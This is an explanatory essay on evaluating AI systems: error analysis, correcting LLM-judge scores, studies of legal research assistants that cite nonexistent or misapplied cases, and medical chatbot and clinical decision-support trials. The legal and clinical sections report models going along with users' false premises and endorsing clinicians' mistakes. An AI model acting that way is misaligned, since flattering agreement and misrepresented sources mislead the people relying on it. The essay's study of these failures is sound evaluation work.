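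Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria by grading. A reviewer of leasing conversations should therefore go back over the early ones after finishing, because the reviewer's standard may have changed along the way.

The study was small and the sessions with the tool lasted at most 40 minutes, so it shows that drift happens but not how long it continues. Drift also isn't always an improvement. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. After reading forty abrupt call transfers, a reviewer might start to think they are normal. If the team wrote down requirements before reading, such as those from a hazard analysis, the reviewer can compare the new standard with them.

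### When to stop, and help from newer tools

In 2025, Husain and Shankar recommended reading at least 100 conversations, but they chose that number mainly to avoid intimidating beginners. Their actual rule was to stop when new conversations no longer revealed new kinds of failure, which social scientists call theoretical saturation. Shankar said some people reach it after 60, 40 or even 15. Strick van Linschoten estimates that reading 100 traces takes about an hour, or 36 seconds each. That seems feasible for a short exchange about apartments but not for a discharge summary based on weeks of hospital notes.

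Husain and Shankar have since changed their advice. In the September 2026 revision of *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025), they recommend that an AI agent first group the traces and pick a varied starting sample. The reviewer then annotates at least 30 traces themselves, and the agent searches the rest for failures like those in the notes. The reviewer accepts or rejects its suggestions and continues until saturation. About 100 varied traces is still a sensible pool, but the reviewer doesn't have to read them all in order.

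*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool for this called Error Discovery. As the reviewer writes notes, the tool updates the list of failure modes and checks earlier conversations for each new pattern. It also uses the notes to choose which conversation the reviewer should see next. Updating the list this way should help with criteria drift, because a reviewer who discovers a new problem in the fortieth conversation does not have to remember which of the first 39 also had it.

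But a sample chosen because it probably contains failures cannot show how common they are. If the agent picks 50 conversations that look like bad handovers and 20 of them are, the true rate across all conversations could still be 2%. A team that wants to estimate the rate needs a separate random sample. The agent may also find many more examples of known problems and few new ones, making it look as though the reviewer has reached saturation. Starting with a varied sample reduces this risk but does not remove it.

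### What academic researchers found in multi-agent systems

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) used a similar process on a larger scale to study systems in which several language-model agents share a task, as when one writes a program and another reviews it. They closely analyzed 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes in three groups, covering system design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. Typical failures are repeating a step, losing the conversation history, and failing to ask for clarification. They also built an LLM judge to label more traces, and published over 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks.

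To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. This is a high score, though it is based on few traces.

Reviewers agreed less in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three software engineers practised on examples and then used four broader categories based on the same list. They reached a kappa of 0.62 when choosing the main category for each failure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because that study used a different version of kappa and choosing one main category may be harder than listing every one that applies. Still, a team that borrows a published list should not assume its reviewers will apply it as consistently as the people who wrote it.

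A borrowed list of failure modes may also not fit. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents with separate owners and private information. Three of the 14 modes, including repeating a step, have no counterpart there because they depend on the agents sharing a process. That setting also has failures that aren't among the 14, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. Nurture Boss therefore has good reason to make its own list, since no published one is likely to cover virtual tours.

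A sampling experiment in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how many traces such a list requires. The researchers drew random samples of different sizes from 3,211 failed traces with 26 detailed labels in all. Samples of 50 contained every broad category and, on average, 80.8% of the detailed labels. The average rose to 95.4% with 500 traces and 99.2% with 2,000. The labels that took longest to appear included agents misreading tool output and agents giving in to each other too easily.

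These results support Husain and Shankar's view that a modest sample reveals the main problems. But the experiment understates the effort a real team would need, because every trace in it was a failure. If one leasing conversation in five goes wrong, a reviewer has to read about 250 to see 50 failures. A label also counted as found whenever it appeared in the sample, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem.

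### Checking and correcting an LLM judge

Suppose Nurture Boss wants to know every week how often its assistant handles handovers properly. Nobody can read thousands of conversations, so the company uses an LLM judge, but first it has to compare the judge's labels with the expert's. Husain and Shankar divide the labelled conversations into three parts. They use 10–20% as examples in the judge's instructions, 40–45% to test and revise those instructions, and the rest for a final test on conversations that did not shape the judge.

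A single accuracy figure would hide the most important problem, a judge that misses failures. If the assistant gets 99% of handovers right, a judge that passes everything is 99% accurate and never catches a failure. Husain and Shankar therefore measure the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

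With both rates, the team can correct the judge's score. The judge passes most of the good outputs and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = TPR × true pass rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 85% of conversations, with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.60. The true pass rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.58, or about 78%. For 1,000 conversations, the numbers look like this.

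| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good handovers | 760 | 16 | 776 |
| Bad handovers | 90 | 134 | 224 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 150 failures when there are about 224. The correction makes the total more accurate but does not identify the 90 bad conversations that the judge passed.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval, which the team needs because it has only estimates of the two rates. If the judge caught 12 of 20 bad conversations, the measured TNR is 0.60, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.78. Even with the other two figures fixed, the corrected pass rate could then be anywhere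 from about 65% to 83%. Labelling more bad conversations would narrow this range. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction also becomes unstable when TPR + TNR − 1 is small, meaning the judge can barely tell good outputs from bad.

The rates must also stay the same on the new conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments in each pair were similar. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs. In none of these did both comments come from human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the rates also held for such pairs. Nurture Boss would face the same difficulty if it labelled text messages and then used the judge on phone calls. The rates can also change after the developers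 fix the obvious handover failures, because the remaining ones may be harder for the judge to spot, which would lower its TNR.

The correction cannot work in some systems. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore in *Catching One in Five*. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, but the system's automatic pass-or-fail gate passed all 100. A gate that passes everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

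The judge's notes covered many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the cart's contents, and the judge marked 113 of them as faults of "brand voice". It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so had no suitable category. Its scores also didn't affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The developers could have caught both faults by reading some conversations that the gate had passed. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found in the wider study had no category in the judge's instructions.

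### Rare failures

The main limitation of reading a sample is that rare failures seldom appear in it. If a failure occurs once in 500 conversations, the chance that a random sample of 100 misses it completely is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. Meanwhile, an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a month would make this mistake about 20 times a month. A reviewer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would have to read about 1,500 conversations. At Strick van Linschoten's pace that takes 15 hours, which may be worth it for a serious failure, but the reviewer would still have to recognise one bad conversation among hundreds of ordinary ones.

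It can help to choose conversations that are more likely to contain problems. Husain and Shankar suggest looking at those with complaints, unusual length, many tool calls or slow replies. However, some of the worst failures may have none of these signs. Suppose a resident texts that the hallway smells faintly of gas. The assistant books a maintenance visit for Thursday, and the resident thanks it. The conversation is short, nobody complains, and a judge that checks whether the assistant books repairs correctly would pass it.

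A hazard analysis that started from injury to a resident would probably list this failure before it happened. The team could then send the assistant a few dozen messages about gas, smoke and flooding, including vague and misspelled ones, and check that it tells the resident to call the emergency line every time. The team could also search all the assistant's past conversations for words such as "gas" and "smell", and read every match.

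## Legal research tools: testing for false and misused citations

A false answer about the law can look correct, even to a lawyer, until someone opens the cases it cites. This makes it harder to catch than a tour date in the past, which any apartment manager can see is wrong. Evaluators of legal research tools therefore have to check the sources as well as the answer.

In the US and other common-law countries, courts have to follow earlier decisions by higher courts, so much of legal research is finding past cases and working out whether they still apply. Only a case's holding, meaning what the court decided, binds later courts. The rest of the text may include the losing side's argument or a rule the court rejects, and a later court can overrule the whole decision.

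LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the US. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they released assistants that search their collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the search step reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims on three of the companies' products. They registered their questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. (They had already tried one of them.)

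### Invented cases and misused cases

The best-known failure is citing a case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases made up by ChatGPT. Linking every citation to a legal database should prevent most such failures, because the database has no entry for an invented case.

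But a tool can also cite a real case that does not support its claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named a real case in which a different judge had written the opinion. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the advertised sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could attach *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, to every answer and still meet that standard.

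Misused cases are also harder to catch. A lawyer can often catch an invented case by looking up its name, but has to read a misused one, separate the holding from everything else, and check that no later court has overruled it.

### Questions built from expected failures

Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted 162 questions and took another 40 unchanged from an existing legal test set and a bar exam preparation book. They grouped the 202 questions into four categories.

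| Kind of question | Number | Failure it could reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Misstating a rule or a holding | Should a court dismiss a claim against an airline over a fatal crash? |
| Depends on place or date | 70 | Applying another court's rule, or one that no longer holds | In the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
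| False premise | 22 | Going along with the user's mistake | Find a case saying that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can face a theft charge |
| Factual recall | 30 | Getting a simple fact wrong | Who wrote the majority opinion in a particular 1994 case? |

Each category reflects a reason to expect errors. Search software mostly matches the wording of a question, but whether a case applies also depends on the court and the date. Earlier research had found that general chatbots tended to accept false premises and were unreliable on basic facts about cases. False premises are a particular danger for people without a lawyer, who are less likely to know their question contains a mistake.

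The questions were deliberately difficult, and lawyers' everyday questions may be easier. Magesh and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. The results can still test the claim that searching a legal database had solved the problem, since even a modest number of failures would contradict it.

### Scoring the answer and its source

The researchers marked whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

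| Answer | Source cited | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| Declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

"Hallucinated" therefore covers both false answers and correct answers with the wrong source. A single false statement made a whole answer incorrect, but an answer that dealt with only part of the question could still count as correct. This means the study would miss many omissions, which were the more common error in the clinical notes discussed earlier.

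Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it is faithful to the documents the search returned. Magesh and colleagues also required those documents to be law that applied to the question. The pump company's assistant, which accurately quoted a superseded manual, would pass the usual test but fail theirs.

Three people shared the original marking, and a fourth independently marked a sample of 48 answers using only the written instructions. The fourth marker agreed with the original mark on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good for a difficult task that takes legal knowledge and careful reading, but the markers still disagreed on seven of the 48 answers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two tools would not mean much.

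### How often the tools failed

The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at similar rates overall, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, and roughly 45% for Ask Practical Law AI.

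Magesh and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, without giving it any documents to search. It hallucinated more often than all three specialist tools. However, it also declined less often than the two Thomson Reuters products, and when those products did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Some of their apparent advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions. The instructions for GPT-4 also told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably discouraged it from declining. (A widely quoted hallucination rate of 58–82% for general chatbots comes from an earlier study with different questions, so it is not a fair comparison.)

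Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's contained more statements that could be false. Length probably explains less than half of the gap, though. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, the extra length would have raised Lexis+ AI's 21% to

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

or about 31%, well below Westlaw's 44%.

Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions that depended on place or date, as the researchers had expected. But the tools also failed often on general questions, including some from the bar exam. Questions with false premises caused less trouble than expected. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake, while Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions. There were only 22 of them, so the result is encouraging but not precise. The marking was also more generous on these questions,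 because an answer counted as correct even if it only said that it had found no relevant sources.

### Search, authority and reading

A team that wants to fix a tool needs to know where its errors start. Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, though they could not see which passages reached the model.

Some errors began when the tools retrieved irrelevant sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar. For the plane crash question, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which the tool would have had to identify before searching.

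At other times, the tool used a source that did not apply. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

A model can also misread a relevant case. Westlaw reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described what the game's owner had announced, and the court had taken no such position.

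| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because an answer could have several causes, or none that the researchers could identify. They also understate Westlaw's search problems relative to Lexis+ AI's, because Westlaw had about twice as many hallucinated answers. Multiplying by the overall hallucination rates shows that poor search contributed to about 8% of all Lexis+ AI's answers and 7% of Westlaw's. Inapplicable sources contributed to 6% and 8%, and faulty reading or reasoning to 5% and 20%. Nearly all of the difference between the two products therefore came from how the model read and reasoned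 about the documents, so a better search engine would not have closed the gap.

One of Westlaw's safeguards may also have made errors harder to detect. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, the answer kept the false statement but omitted the citation that would have exposed it. Each step could have worked as intended, as with the shop's filter that deleted phone numbers.

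### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides, templates and checklists written by the company's lawyers, not court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes one critic, Lambert, who told the researchers to use the actual legal research tool. Thomson Reuters argued in *AI on Trial* that it had never intended Ask Practical Law AI for researching court decisions and legislation, and had designed it to decline questions outside its own material.

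That is a good reason not to count the 62% of answers that were incomplete as failures of the product. It does less to excuse the hallucinated answers, since a tool designed to decline such questions should have declined those too. Magesh and colleagues add that Thomson Reuters offered the tool on the Westlaw platform and marketed the guides for general legal research.

The researchers had also asked three times for access to AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company says it provided access in the days before publication, after seeing a draft. The researchers say they received access only after releasing their results. They then ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research and published a new version of the study within weeks. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research, the product the company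 had recommended, hallucinated almost twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

According to Practice Source, Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". Both figures could be right, because customers may ask easier questions and the company may have counted some answers as accurate that the researchers marked incomplete or badly sourced. Outsiders would need the company's questions and marking rules to find out. LexisNexis (2024) quoted the study in its marketing.

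### Testing products that outsiders cannot open

Access affected the testing as well as the choice of product. LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated testing, so the researchers pasted every question into the products by hand and marked the answers themselves. This manual work is partly why they used only 202 questions. They also noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses changed during the study, but could not tell whether LexisNexis had changed the software or its supplier had changed the model.

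Once the questions are published, a company could fix those examples without fixing the underlying problem, or the questions could end up in a model's training data. Magesh and colleagues therefore kept a random half of the questions private for future tests.

Law firms can test products before buying them, but few have the time. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) cites Paul Weiss, a large firm that spent nearly a year and a half testing one product. The firm did not develop "hard metrics" because checking the answers took so much work that any time saved was difficult to measure. A small firm would probably not do better, and other firms can't use conclusions that a large firm keeps private.

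### Later tests and newer products

The rates of 17% and 33% describe products from spring 2024. They do not cover the second generation of Lexis+ AI, which LexisNexis released before the journal article appeared. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the rates in the present tense in June 2026. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) more sensibly advises caution because the versions tested were old. It also describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. That brief shows that a filing prepared with a newer specialist product can still contain errors, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

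Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published a broader comparison in October 2025. Its February report had covered tasks such as summarising documents and left legal research for later, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The October test put 200 questions about US law to practising lawyers and four AI products: Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Vals scored whether each answer was correct, whether valid legal sources supported it, and whether it was clear enough to send to a client, according to Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Legal Cheek, 2025). Magesh and colleagues also assessed correctness and support separately.

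All four products outscored the lawyers overall, and Counsel Stack did best. The specialist tools beat ChatGPT only slightly overall, but by six points on how well sources supported the answers (Mondaq's *README*). That lead matters because good sources make an answer much easier for a lawyer to check. The products had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for particular citations (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*). Vals asked each question once, without follow-ups, so the results may understate what the tools could do for a practised user.

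These results do not show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have fixed the problems found in 2024, because neither took part. A third large supplier, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit products for large organisations (LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025)). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier completed the test and then did not want its results made public. If companies can drop out when they dislike their scores, the published scores will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

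Both studies also tested the tools by themselves, while in practice a lawyer reads the answer before using it. A controlled trial could give lawyers similar research tasks and let a random half of them use the tool. Experts who don't know which lawyers used it would then count the false statements and bad citations in the finished work. The trial would also have to record time spent checking, because a tool that writes a memo in a minute saves little time if the lawyer then spends two hours reading the cases it cites.

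### When the lawyer's check fails

A lawyer's duty to check the work should stop both invented and misused cases from reaching a judge. That check failed in *Mata v. Avianca*, the familiar example, and a more recent case shows that knowing about the danger isn't enough. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

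The cases were real, so a check that only confirmed their existence would have passed both versions. The firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa writes that the court made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm. A hospital or law firm that lists "a professional reviews the output" as a safeguard should therefore specify what the reviewer has to do. Here, the reviewer would have had to open each case and compare its holding with the sentence in the brief.

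### Why a count of court cases gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, so many are not failures by a lawyer. The database records misused cited cases separately from invented ones. It lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones in a UK immigration matter from November 2025, where a lawyer was responsible.

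An error rate would be the number of AI-assisted filings with such errors divided by the total number of AI-assisted filings. The database supplies neither number because, according to its description (beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*), it does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. A false citation appears only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Opponents and judges probably notice invented cases more often than misused ones. Coverage is best in the US, where court records are easier to obtain.

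The number of AI-assisted filings is also uncertain. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection (KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026)). Such estimates depend on AI-text detectors, which can wrongly flag human writing and become less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, according to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of a different study. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors on documented hallucination cases, which should help with legal language. But people who file invented citations may edit AI text less than other users do, so the detectors may still miss filings that were edited more carefully.

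Trends in the database are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI tools for the decline. That may be right, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. The database now has 1,390 cases from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. In late December 2025, it held only 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and the recent quarters may grow in the same way. The decline could also mean that filings cite fewer invented cases but misuse more real ones, an error that fewer people notice.

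To measure how often filings contain false or misused citations, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

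## Medical advice tools: testing the people and the software together

A model that answers medical questions correctly in tests can still fail to help the people who use it. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, and a busy clinician may click past a warning. A test without people therefore covers only part of the system. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly argue that evaluators of diagnostic software should judge the whole path from its output to a decision about a patient.

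### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios about symptoms someone might have at home. They had to name the possible conditions and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

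The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the best action about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Those odds imply that the comparison group still failed to name one more than half the time, so the result is hardly evidence that search engines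 work well.

The models' own score for recommending actions was also poor. Even if every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice exactly, more than 40% would have made the wrong choice.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the right answer disappeared.

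| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition, averaged over the three models |
|---|---|
| Model receives the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened when participants described their symptoms to the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Patients often don't know which details are important, which is why doctors ask so many questions.

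The models also made errors. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model's replies advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop, between what the model suggested and what the participant reported, was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Teaching the model to ask better questions would reduce the first drop but might do little about the second, which probably requires clearer advice about which condition to take seriously.

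### Why simulated patients did not reveal the problem

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations using the same scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

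The simulations' errors varied across scenarios, so a developer could not correct for them as if the results were always too optimistic by the same amount. The scenarios in which simulated patients identified conditions well were not the ones in which people did, and the two groups' success at choosing an action was only weakly related. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

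One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient describes the symptoms in an orderly way and recognises the important condition when it reads the reply. A developer could instruct it to forget details or ask vague questions, but would first have to study real people to learn which details they leave out.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from a standard set of medical exam questions. For some scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

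The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. They may ask better follow-up questions, which could narrow the gap, although Bean and colleagues point out that higher exam scores might widen it. The participants were also not ill. Someone who is ill can notice new symptoms and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may be frightened or in pain. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot in use today would perform. The more lasting finding is that neither exams nor simulated patients predicted the results with real people.

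### Advice that clinicians have to ask for

Trained users might do better. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied this more thoroughly than most organisations, using its tool AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training plus a supervised internship and often work without a doctor nearby.

In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to send the patient's notes to an OpenAI model for comment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Some clinicians used the button mainly for difficult cases and skipped it when they felt sure, so they would miss the advice when they were confident but wrong.

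Clinicians rated 31% of the replies and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. A panel of Kenyan physicians was more critical when it reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The advice nearly always followed local guidelines, but 115 replies (7.8%) contained a recommendation that the panel considered potentially harmful. The panel had major concerns about 37 of these.

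Penda's earlier audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample that size would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. Penda's lowest score was for "actively harmful" advice, while the later panel also counted minor concerns. If only the panel's major concerns counted, the chance of finding none would be about 8%.

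The review also compared the advice with clinicians' final notes. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes 58% of the time, whereas clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient. Much of this difference may come from reluctance to change a decision, rather than from clinicians trusting the tool more when it was wrong. In a later audit of the major concerns, most involved the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, while following helpful advice meant changing the plan. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits.

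### Moving the alerts and coaching the clinicians

The second version runs automatically, but the clinician still makes every decision. When the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means optional advice is available, and red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda took several attempts to get the timing of its AI check right. Penda first ran the check when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda then ran the check when the clinician moved on from a box on the screen. But closing one red alert triggered a check of the next box, which the clinician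 might still be filling in, and this produced another red alert. An early design also showed nothing when the check found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda solved this by showing a green tick instead.

Testing before launch revealed all of these problems but missed a delay that appeared only in the clinics. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system slowed down when many people used it at once, so its advice arrived too late to be useful. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

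Clinicians still ignored many alerts. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when last checked. The rate started at 35–40%, about the same as in a comparison group whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Penda also improved the system's speed and instructions in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from coaching.

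A target like this can encourage people to write whatever turns the screen green. The colours were still informative about treatment, where independent physicians found errors in 68% of visits left in red and 34% of those left in green. But for the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who did not, whom Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. (Its abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

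After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 49% with it. During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance.

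Those totals are less certain than the difference between them. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained a treatment error, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.22, compared with 0.77 for the graders in the study of legal research tools. Random disagreement like this tends to hide differences between groups, so it does not explain the improvement.

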